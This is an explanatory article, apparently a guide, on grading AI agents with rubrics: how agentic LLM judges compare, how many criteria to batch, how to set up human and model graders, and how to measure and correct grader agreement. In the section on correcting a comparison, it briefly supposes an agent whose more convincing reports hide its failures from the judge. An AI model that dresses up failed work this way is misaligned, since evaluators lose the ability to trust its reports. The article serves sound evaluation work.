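On the banking tasks, Gandalf's F1 of 0.864 was only slightly above Archipelago's 0.852, a difference that could be chance, but Gandalf cost about a fifth as much. Gandalf grades half of a rubric in one session and reuses the files it has already opened. AutoRubric resends the whole trace for every criterion, so its grading cost more than five times the $14.36 spent producing the agents' work. With the more expensive GPT-5.4 as the judge, AutoRubric spent $189 on a single task before Dücker and colleagues stopped it. Archipelago did worse with OpenAI's models. With GPT-5.4-Mini, its F1 was 0.742, compared with 0.883 for Gandalf.

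The graders ranked differently on the personal tasks. AutoRubric came second, with an F1 of 0.934 against Gandalf's 0.955, at less than a fifth of the cost. Many of the criteria for these tasks are about whether the agent sent a message or created an event, and a trace records such actions. Archipelago works from snapshots of the files and wrongly rejected half of the criteria that people had marked as met. Reading the trace may therefore be good enough for a rubric mostly about actions.

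Opening the files gave Gandalf little advantage on criteria about visual presentation. It was wrong on 16.1% of them, and AutoRubric, which never saw the finished slides, was wrong on 17.0%. Gandalf was also wrong on 15.4% of criteria that involved tracing a value from one place to another, compared with 4.8% for checking a stated number. A team with a little expert time could use it to check layout and links between files.

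Gandalf also accepts domain guidance, written once for all the tasks, on matters such as accounting conventions. Adding this guidance made the judge stricter, so it caught more real faults but also raised more false alarms, with no measurable effect on F1. Giving the judge the market-data tools that the agents had used made no measurable difference either. Dücker and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents had already saved most of the data and many criteria state the expected value, such as "within ±5% of $102.1bn". Guidance might be more useful for a rubric that doesn't state expected values.

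The choice of model mattered more:

| Model running Gandalf | F1, banking | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.895 | $48.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.866 | $45.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | $19.83 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.847 | $7.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.719 | $6.16 |

A newer or more expensive model wasn't always a better judge. GPT-6.1-Sol cost more than GPT-5.4-Mini and scored lower.

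Dücker and colleagues were testing their own product, Gandalf, so their comparison with RewardKit is a useful check. RewardKit is the grading component of Harbor, the software behind the benchmark tasks that Shi and colleagues reviewed, and its developers arrived at the same approach at about the same time. With GPT-5.4-Mini, RewardKit matched Gandalf on the banking tasks at a lower cost, reaching an F1 of 0.884 for $10.68. The good results therefore seem to come from letting a judge investigate in the agent's own environment rather than from anything specific to Gandalf. But one run on each of 24 tasks is limited evidence, stronger agents may make mistakes that are harder to find, and outsiders can't rerun the tests on the personal tasks.

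### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

Anthropic suggests grading each dimension of a task with a separate LLM judge, but offers this as practical advice and reports no experiment on it. Rao and Callison-Burch made separate judges the default in AutoRubric to guard against the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression influences every mark. Psychologists described the effect in human raters a century ago.

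An LLM judge's verdict on one criterion can change when the prompt includes other criteria. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B judged answers to medical questions twice, once with each criterion alone and once with up to ten together. The two verdicts matched on 88.7% of the criteria, but they matched on every criterion for only 36% of the answers. Chance variation can't explain this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the prompt didn't change. The experiment measured only consistency, not which verdict was more often right.

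In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested five ways to use an LLM judge and recommend the simplest, in which the judge reads the whole rubric in one prompt and returns one overall score. The other four were judging a list of items one by one and adding up the results, having a model break the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, having a model rewrite the rubric, and tuning the prompt automatically on synthetic examples.

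Their headline result is that the single rubric cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure says little about splitting up a rubric, because the baseline was a weaker model that also got the whole rubric in one prompt. A fairer test is to compare two methods on the same model. This table gives the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale, on two of the four datasets:

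| Judge | Agent logs, whole rubric | Agent logs, item by item | Biology answers, whole rubric | Biology answers, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 7.6 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.1 | 8.6 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.5 | 13.1 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.0 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 15.5 |

Grading with the whole rubric at once worked better for every model on the 70 agent logs. On the 48 biology answers, where a rubric could have up to 22 items, it worked better for the two larger models and worse for the three smaller ones. Many of these differences could be due to chance, but Dev and colleagues plausibly suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once. All five are older models that don't reason at length before answering, so current judges may behave differently.

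Shi and colleagues also found that asking a judge about each of 12 failure modes separately worked worse than having it pick up to three from the full list.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the judges had different tasks. RAND's judges had to match an expert's total score, which a judge can do even if it gets two criteria wrong in opposite directions. Those errors cancel out in the total but mislead a developer who needs to know what failed. Shi and colleagues' judge had to find the best explanation for a failed run, which meant comparing the possible failure modes. When asked about each mode separately, it could answer "no" every time. Most rubric criteria can be judged independently. An expense sheet can have both wrong totals and missing labels, and a grader can check for one without considering the other. Anthropic's advice suits criteria like these best, particularly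 when the work is short enough to send to the judge many times.

With long runs, separate judging also means paying for the judge to find the same evidence again. Dücker and colleagues varied the number of criteria that Gandalf graded in one session:

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

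Grading criteria in smaller batches helped until the batches reached 16 criteria, and going smaller only added cost. The differences are small, and Dücker and colleagues didn't test grading one criterion per session. RewardKit matched Gandalf while grading each whole rubric in one session.

The evidence from shorter texts is also mixed. According to Han and Kim, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), which tested judges on essays and on following instructions, found that separate calls tend to bring LLM judges into closer agreement with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch had three LLM judges grade 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion both ways, and the main conclusions about the judges were the same.

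Batches of about 16 criteria are a reasonable starting point for an agentic judge, with easily confused criteria in the same batch. For short texts, both methods are easy to try on runs that people have already labelled. Once a team has chosen its batches, it should keep them and the order of the criteria fixed, because regrouping the criteria can change the verdicts on the same work.

### Setting up human graders

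Human graders are worth paying for only if they know the subject. In a small pilot, Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants grade school essays and three research assistants with little training in biology grade biology answers. Each item took them about five or six minutes. GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts' scores than they did, by 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 on the biology answers after an adjustment for differences between graders, though only the essay gap was statistically clear. The model cost less than a thousandth as much. A team that can't get experts shouldn't assume that any human grader is better than a model, though six amateurs are too few to prove that LLM judges beat non-experts in general.

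A grading round with experts can go like this:

1. Choose people who could do the task themselves, and give them the files in their original format. A formula or a hidden sheet may not survive conversion to PDF.
2. Train them on a few runs with agreed verdicts, including borderline ones. Each grader should commit to a verdict before seeing the answer and the reason for it. Keep these runs out of any later measurement of agreement.
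3. Hide the name of the agent, any automatic score and the other graders' verdicts. Hide the weights too, so that nobody is tempted to go easy on a criterion because it costs ten points. Mix runs from different agents together, or a grader who becomes stricter over the week will penalize whichever agent comes last.
4. Have two people mark every criterion separately and note where they found the evidence. If that costs too much, choose the runs for double marking at random, not because they look difficult.
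5. Give the disagreements to a third, more senior person, along with a sample of the verdicts on which both graders agreed. Save the original verdicts.

The bankers disagreed on 7.9% of their verdicts, or about 195 criteria, so the fifth step took far less work than a third full marking would have. Some of the agreed verdicts are also worth checking, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

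### Setting up an LLM judge

An agentic judge needs access to the work without being able to change it. Gandalf starts its judge only after the agent has finished. The judge works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, and its tools can't alter the original work or data. Gandalf gives it the task instructions and the criteria but not the weights. If a session ends without a verdict on some criteria, Gandalf leaves them blank and prompts the judge again, so that a crash in the grader doesn't count as a failure by the agent.

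The prompt should ask for evidence first and the verdict last. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it. For the expense sheet, the judge could give the cell it checked, the value there and the matching value in the company's records, then decide. Rao and Callison-Burch warn in *Autorubric* that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. A cell reference is still useful because a person can look it up in a few seconds.

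Anthropic also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't invent a reason. The rubric must then define how that answer affects the score. AutoRubric can leave the criterion out of the total, give it no points or partial points, or treat it as failed. Leaving the criterion out can reward an agent for omitting its sources. A missing report should count as a failure. If the judge's software can't open a file, the answer is "Unknown" and a person should review the file.

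Worked examples help some judges and not others. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded answers to college chemistry questions, and its accuracy on other answers rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of its 819 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. On a set of chatbot conversations, removing three examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each version once, so differences this small could be noise. Examples should include similar numbers of "met" and "unmet" verdicts, or the judge may become biased toward one. They should never come from the runs used to test the judge.

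A team has to keep the model version fixed for as long as it compares scores. A provider can change the model behind a general name, so it is safer to use a dated version or an open model that the team runs itself. F1 alone won't reveal the effect of a switch. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol in Gandalf, F1 fell by only 0.015, which could be chance. But the new judge caught 92 more faults per pass and wrongly rejected 155 more criteria. The share of criteria marked as met would have dropped from about 66% to 56%, with no change in the agents' work. Before switching, a team should grade a saved set of runs with the new judge and publish the old and new scores side by side.

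Setting the grading model's temperature to zero makes its output less random, so its verdicts are more consistent when it grades the same run again. Dev and colleagues did this, but many reasoning models don't support it. For those models, grading a sample of runs several times will show how much the verdicts vary.

The last step before using the judge is to test it on runs that experts have labelled, counting separately the faults it missed and the good work it rejected. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three LLM judges graded research plans that experts had also graded. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "violated" marks but only 22% to 49% of their "satisfied" marks. The paper suggests that judges and experts treated partly satisfied criteria differently. If so, stating in each criterion how much is enough to satisfy it might help more than using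 a better model.

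## Measuring agreement between graders

Whether graders agree is really three questions, and a grader can do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | What to compare | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does one grader repeat itself? | The same grader's verdicts on the same runs at two different times | Whether the verdicts are right |
| Do different graders agree? | Verdicts that two or more graders gave separately | Whether they share a mistake |
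| Does a judge match adjudicated labels? | The judge's verdicts and the labels people settled on after resolving their disagreements | Whether those people were right |

When a judge grades the same run twice and gives opposite verdicts on a criterion, one verdict must be wrong. So even without human labels, we know that a judge that contradicts itself on 10% of criteria is wrong in at least 5% of its verdicts. A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

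Graders can also differ in how strict they are. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians each classify 20 fetal heart-rate recordings as normal or abnormal. Four of them each call 30% to 45% abnormal, and the fifth calls 60% abnormal. Nobody knows the right answers, so there is no way to tell from these rates whether the fifth is too strict or the others are too lenient.

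When a judge is compared with adjudicated labels, the labels count as the truth, so the useful measures are sensitivity (the share of real failures the judge flags) and specificity (the share of sound runs it clears).

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, starts from how often two graders would agree by chance. Suppose one grader says a failure is present in a share $p_1$ of runs and the other in a share $p_2$. If each kept to that rate but chose the runs at random, both would say "present" in $p_1p_2$ of the runs and both would say "absent" in $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The agreement expected by chance is the sum:

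$$P_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If the graders actually agree on a share $P_o$, they have beaten chance by $P_o-P_e$. The most they could have beaten it by is $1-P_e$. Kappa is the ratio:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=1-\frac{1-P_o}{1-P_e}$$

The table applies this to two invented failure modes, each with 200 verdicts from two graders.

| | Rare failure | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both say present | 4 | 92 |
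| Only grader 1 says present | 8 | 8 |
| Only grader 2 says present | 8 | 8 |
| Both say absent | 180 | 92 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Share each grader marks present | 6% | 50% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The right-hand form of the formula, which compares disagreements, explains the gap. The graders disagree 16 times in both cases. Random marking would produce 100 disagreements for the common failure, so 16 is very few. It would produce only about 23 for the rare failure, because two graders who rarely flag anything mostly agree by leaving runs unflagged.

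Raw agreement can rise even when a grader stops doing the work. If grader 2 marked every run "absent" without reading it, raw agreement on the rare failure would rise from 92% to 94%, but kappa would fall to 0.

Kappa depends on how common the failure is as well as on how good the graders are. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of failures, correctly pass 95% of runs without the failure, and make their errors independently. If half of the runs contain the failure, the graders agree on 86% of verdicts and kappa is 0.72. If one run in 20 contains it, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.41. The graders are equally skilled in both cases, so a lower kappa for a rarer failure mode doesn't necessarily mean that its definition is worse.

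### Two remedies for rare failures

One remedy is to calculate agreement separately for "present" and "absent" verdicts. If $a$ is the number of runs that both graders flag, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one of them flags, and $d$ is the number that neither flags, then

$$\text{positive agreement}=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}\qquad\text{negative agreement}=\frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

For the rare failure, positive agreement is 8/24, or 0.33, and negative agreement is 360/376, or 0.96. When one grader flags a run, the other also flags it a third of the time. Positive agreement uses the same formula as F1, with a second grader in place of the human labels. It does not correct for chance. Graders who both flagged a share $p$ of runs at random would score $p$, so 0.33 is well above the 0.06 expected for this failure but would be poor for one present in half the runs.

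The other remedy is AC1, a statistic from Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, in which $\pi$ is the average share of "present" verdicts:

$$\text{AC1}=\frac{P_o-2\pi(1-\pi)}{1-2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For the rare failure, $\pi$ is 0.06 and the chance term is 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113), or 0.91. Gwet assumes that graders guess on some runs and are certain about the rest, and treats a lopsided split of verdicts as a sign of little guessing. The chance term can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as one verdict's share approaches 100%.

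The remedies give different values, 0.33 and 0.91, because positive agreement leaves out the 180 runs that neither grader flagged, while AC1 counts nearly all of them as real agreement. If the team added 1,800 more runs that neither grader flagged, positive agreement would stay at 0.33, AC1 would rise to 0.99, and kappa would rise only from 0.29 to 0.33. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* shows that kappa approaches positive agreement when the runs that neither grader flags are very numerous.

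Statisticians disagree about which behaviour is the flaw. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat a low kappa alongside high raw agreement as a paradox to be resolved. They recommend Bangdiwala's B, another statistic that stays close to raw agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. It is also 0.91 for the rare failure. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one verdict accounts for more than about 60% of cases.

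*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) objects that AC1's term for chance agreement is actually the disagreement expected by chance when both graders flag at the same rate. In one of its examples, adapted here to rubrics, two graders each flag 10% of the runs but never the same run. This is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

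That example is a strong argument against relying on AC1 for a failure mode, because the criterion exists to find failures and these graders never found the same one. AC1 suits a team that only wants to know how often a second grader would return the same verdict, though raw agreement is a simpler measure of that. For a rare failure, a team should publish positive agreement, negative agreement and the four counts, so that readers can calculate any of the other statistics.

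### Ordered scales, larger panels and total scores

Cohen's kappa covers two graders and unordered verdicts. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, match other statistics to other kinds of data. For rubrics, the main choices are these:

| Situation | Statistic | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, an ordered scale | Weighted kappa | The result depends on the weights |
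| Three or more graders, or missing verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha | It doesn't separate a consistently strict grader from random error |
| Total scores | Intraclass correlation | It has several versions, which can give very different results |

Weighted kappa makes larger disagreements cost more. If $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of runs that one grader puts at level $i$ and the other at level $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the cost of that disagreement, then

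$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Suppose two graders rate the same 100 runs as having no fault, a minor fault or a severe one. Each uses these levels 40, 40 and 20 times, respectively. They agree on 60 runs and are one step apart on the rest. Ordinary kappa is 0.38. Weighted kappa is 0.50 with linear weights, which count a two-step disagreement twice as much as a one-step disagreement, and 0.64 with quadratic weights, which count it four times as much. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa should therefore name the weights. If a one-step difference decides whether work is acceptable, ordinary kappa may be less misleading.

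With more than two graders, "agreement" could mean how often all of them agree, how often most do, or how often two of them do, averaged over all pairs. The pairwise average is the usual choice, but it can hide one unusual grader. By this measure, the five obstetricians agree on 73% of recordings, with a kappa of 0.45. Without the fifth, they agree on 88%, with a kappa of 0.75. A team that saw only the figures for all five might rewrite a definition instead of talking to the fifth grader.

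Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, but it accepts any number of graders, any type of scale and missing grades. It suits a project in which five people grade different but overlapping parts of a large set of runs. It doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. For the rare failure above, alpha is 0.29, the same as kappa.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between runs, with the remainder coming from the graders and from random error. Geijer and colleagues list four questions for choosing a version:

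1. Did the same graders score every run?
2. Are they a sample of possible graders, or the only ones who matter?
3. Will the published score come from one grader or from an average of several?
4. Do the scores themselves have to match, or only the differences between runs?

The intraclass correlation can differ greatly depending on whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement. Suppose one grader gives five runs 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and another gives each run 20 points less. The intraclass correlation for consistency is 1, as is an ordinary correlation, but the one for absolute agreement is 0.56. If the team only wants to rank the runs, it can use either grader, because both produce the same ranking. If a run needs 60 points to pass, the first grader passes four runs and the second passes two.

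The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the runs vary in quality. The same grading errors lower it more when the runs are about equally good than when they range from terrible to excellent. A judge that reliably separated weak agents last year may therefore have a low intraclass correlation on this year's agents if they all perform about equally well.

### Why to report each failure mode separately

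Because opposite errors cancel out in a total, two graders can give a run the same score and still disagree about what failed.

Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges grade three commercial research agents on 65 questions with 931 criteria. Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, but they agreed on 78.5% of verdicts on single criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about listing items or giving enough depth. A buyer choosing an agent could use the ranking with some confidence, though only one judge found a statistically clear gap between the top two. A developer trying to improve an agent's critical analysis could rely much less on the verdicts about individual criteria.

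Computing a single kappa from all the verdicts combined can be even more misleading. Suppose one failure mode is present in 95% of runs and another in 5%, and two graders who know these rates mark verdicts at random to match them, without reading the runs. On each failure mode they agree 90.5% of the time, which is exactly what chance predicts, so kappa is 0. In the combined data, each grader marks half of the verdicts "present", so the expected agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.81, even though the graders agree only about which failure is common.

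Rubrics nearly always mix criteria that most runs meet with criteria that few do, so a kappa pooled across criteria will usually overstate how well the graders agree. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends calculating and checking kappa for each category. If a failure mode has only three or four instances, the team should report the counts and say that there are too few to measure agreement.

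### Correcting a failure rate for a judge's errors

Suppose an LLM judge flags a failure in 20% of an agent's runs. In a test against human labels, the judge caught 70% of real failures and cleared 95% of sound runs. The true failure rate probably differs from 20%, because some flags are false alarms and the judge missed some failures.

If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $s$ is the sensitivity and $c$ is the specificity, then the share of runs that the judge flags is

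$$p=s\theta+(1-c)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the failures it catches, and the second is the sound runs it wrongly flags. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}=\frac{0.20+0.95-1}{0.70+0.95-1}=\frac{0.15}{0.65}\approx 23\%$$

This corresponds to about 231 real failures in 1,000 runs. The judge flags 200 runs, of which 162 are real failures and 38 are sound. It misses the other 69 failures.

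Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction for measuring how common a disease is with an imperfect test in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents the same algebra, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates that uses the false-alarm rate, $1-c$, directly.

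The size and direction of the judge's bias depend on the true failure rate. This judge's two kinds of error cancel out when about 14% of runs fail. It flags too few runs when the true rate is higher than that and too many when it is lower. If only 2% of runs failed, it would flag 6.3% of them, and more than three quarters of those flags would be wrong. If it flagged 3% of runs, the formula would give a negative failure rate. That can happen by chance, or because the judge's error rates have changed since the test.

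The correction relies on several assumptions:

- The human labels are right. If people missed the same failures as the judge, its sensitivity will look too high and the corrected rate will be too low.
- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the new runs as on the labelled ones. This requires the same model and prompt, and failures that are about as hard to find.
- The judge does better than chance, which means that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

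The labelled runs don't need to have the same failure rate as the new ones. A team can test the judge on older runs, or on a set with extra failures, as long as the judge finds those failures as easily as it finds failures in the new runs.

### The extra uncertainty

The test of the judge used a limited number of human labels, so the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, with $n$ runs graded by the judge, $m_1$ labelled failures and $m_0$ labelled sound runs, it is

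$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

The denominator is the square of $s+c-1$, which is called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that flags failures and sound runs equally often, and 0.65 for this one. When a judge is weak, J is close to zero, and small errors in the test become large errors in the result.

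Suppose the judge grades 1,000 runs and people label a random sample of 150 runs of the same kind, about 35 of which contain the failure. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is then about 15% to 31%. The interval would barely narrow even if the judge graded an unlimited number of runs, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

A team could also ignore the judge and use the failure rate among the 150 labelled runs. Or it could start from that rate and use the judge to adjust for luck in which runs people happened to label. This last method, called PPI++, calculates

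$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the failure rate in the human labels, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's flag rates on all runs and on the labelled runs. Suppose people find failures in 22% of the labelled runs, and the judge flags 18% of the labelled runs and 20% of all runs. If $\lambda$ is 0.72, the estimate is 0.22 + 0.72 × 0.02, or 23.4%. The method chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the estimate's variance, so $\lambda$ is near zero if the judge is useless.

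The margins below are approximate and treat the runs as independent.

| Method | 95% margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | ±2.5, but around the wrong value |
| Judge's flags, corrected for its error rates | ±8.1 |
| 150 human labels alone | ±6.7 |
| Human labels adjusted by the judge (PPI++) | ±5.2 |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval, which makes it look the most trustworthy. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a worse estimate here than the human labels used to calculate it would give on their own. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction can beat the same number of human labels. Even with unlimited runs to grade, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both. At 95% on both, the correction helps only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested was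 good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

PPI++ is usually the better choice when the labelled runs are a random sample of the current runs. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the labelled runs are old or include extra failures, because then the human labels no longer give the current failure rate and PPI++ can be biased.

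### When the correction reverses a comparison

Testing a judge once and applying the same correction to every agent saves a lot of labelling, but it relies on every agent's failures being equally easy to find. Suppose the judge flags 20% of the runs from each of two agents, and wrongly flags 5% of each agent's successful runs. It catches 70% of the first agent's failures but only 50% of the second's, because the second writes more convincing reports. If the first agent's catch rate is used to correct both, each has an estimated failure rate of 0.15/0.65, or 23%. Using the second agent's own catch rate raises its estimate to 0.15/0.45, or 33%.

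*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong with real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). The table gives the estimated difference in accuracy, where a positive number means Gemma was estimated to be more accurate.

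| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled an error that was already in the wrong direction, and its confidence interval did not reveal the problem. Separate corrections avoided a confident mistake, but their interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

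Fiedler recommends measuring J for every model in the comparison and reporting the difference between them, each with a confidence interval. This requires labels for every model, so some of the expected saving disappears. The shared correction can still distort the comparison when the check finds no clear difference in J. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

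### How many runs to label

The number of real failures in the sample usually matters more than the number of runs. To measure a judge's sensitivity of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, a team needs about 80 real failures. In a random sample, that means labelling about 350 runs if 23% contain the failure, 1,300 if 6% do and 8,000 if 1% do. A judge that catches all 20 failures in a small sample could still miss as many as one in seven overall.

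Adding graders can partly make up for fewer items. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate how many recordings a study needs to estimate raw agreement of about 80% with an interval ten points wide. If 35% of the recordings are abnormal, it needs 144 with three observers, 111 with six and 95 with eight. Six graders would still produce more verdicts in total than three, so adding graders mainly helps when each person has limited time.

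For rare failures, the practical solution is to label a larger share of the runs that the judge flagged than of the rest, then weight the results to correct for this. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 runs, and people label 100 flagged runs and 100 unflagged ones, each chosen at random. They find the failure in 81 of the flagged runs and nine of the unflagged ones. Each labelled run that the judge flagged represents two runs, and each unflagged one represents eight, so the judge caught an estimated 162 failures and missed 72. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 69%, whereas the unweighted counts would give 81 of 90, or 90%. The same weighting gives a failure rate of 23.4%, without the Rogan–Gladen correction.

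Kappa from such a sample doesn't reflect how often graders agree on ordinary runs beyond chance, because the sample contains far more failures than usual. A team should either calculate kappa from a separate random sample or weight the verdicts in the same way.

### Resampling by task

A hundred runs with 20 criteria each produce 2,000 verdicts, but not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. If a judge misreads a file, it may get six criteria wrong at once. When each run has $m$ verdicts and the correlation between the errors on the same run is $\rho$, the variance is larger than for independent verdicts by a factor of

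$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 20 verdicts per run and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 2,000 verdicts are worth about 417 independent ones. A margin of error calculated as if all 2,000 were independent should be more than twice as wide.

Repeated runs on the same task cause the same problem. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents three attempts at each of 284 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of attempts, plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, a margin that treats all 852 attempts as independent. If they were, it would have passed all three attempts on about 8% of tasks. It did so on 29.2%, because some tasks are much easier for it than others. If all three attempts at a task always had the same result, the margin would be 5.8 points, so the right margin for similar tasks in general is between 3.3 and 5.8 points.

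A bootstrap deals with this by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until the sample has as many as the original. Some tasks will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, include all of its runs and all the verdicts on them.
3. Recalculate the statistic, such as kappa for one failure mode.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

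A comparison of two agents on the same tasks should draw one set of tasks per resample and include both agents' results for each task drawn. For a corrected failure rate, each resample should also redraw the labelled runs, so that the interval reflects uncertainty about the judge.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of the whole procedure. It used GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (its specificity). The study used these rates to correct the judge's results on 65,704 pairs. To calculate confidence intervals, it resampled the 82 papers instead of the pairs, and drew new values for sensitivity and specificity each time. It states the main assumption,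 that the judge's error rates are the same across all the pairs.

A bootstrap can't make up for a small number of tasks. With about 20 tasks, the intervals are often too narrow, and if no task in the sample contains a particular failure, no resample will either. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that many statistics packages calculate kappa's standard error as though the true kappa were zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow. With a suitable formula and 200 independent runs, the 95% interval is 0.04 to 0.54 for the rare failure and 0.76 to 0.92 for the common one.

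### The trouble with "substantial agreement"

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the bands as slight (up to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80), and notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary.

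Kappa depends partly on how common a failure is, and the labels don't show this. The two pairs of graders described earlier are equally skilled, but their kappas of 0.72 and 0.41 would be labeled "substantial" and "moderate". The confidence interval for the rare failure's kappa runs from "slight" to "moderate", so its label is uncertain.

Switching to a different statistic can also earn graders a better agreement label for the same verdicts. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* reports that one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which it calls "substantial". Vach and Gerke argue against applying these labels to AC1, because Landis and Koch made them for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

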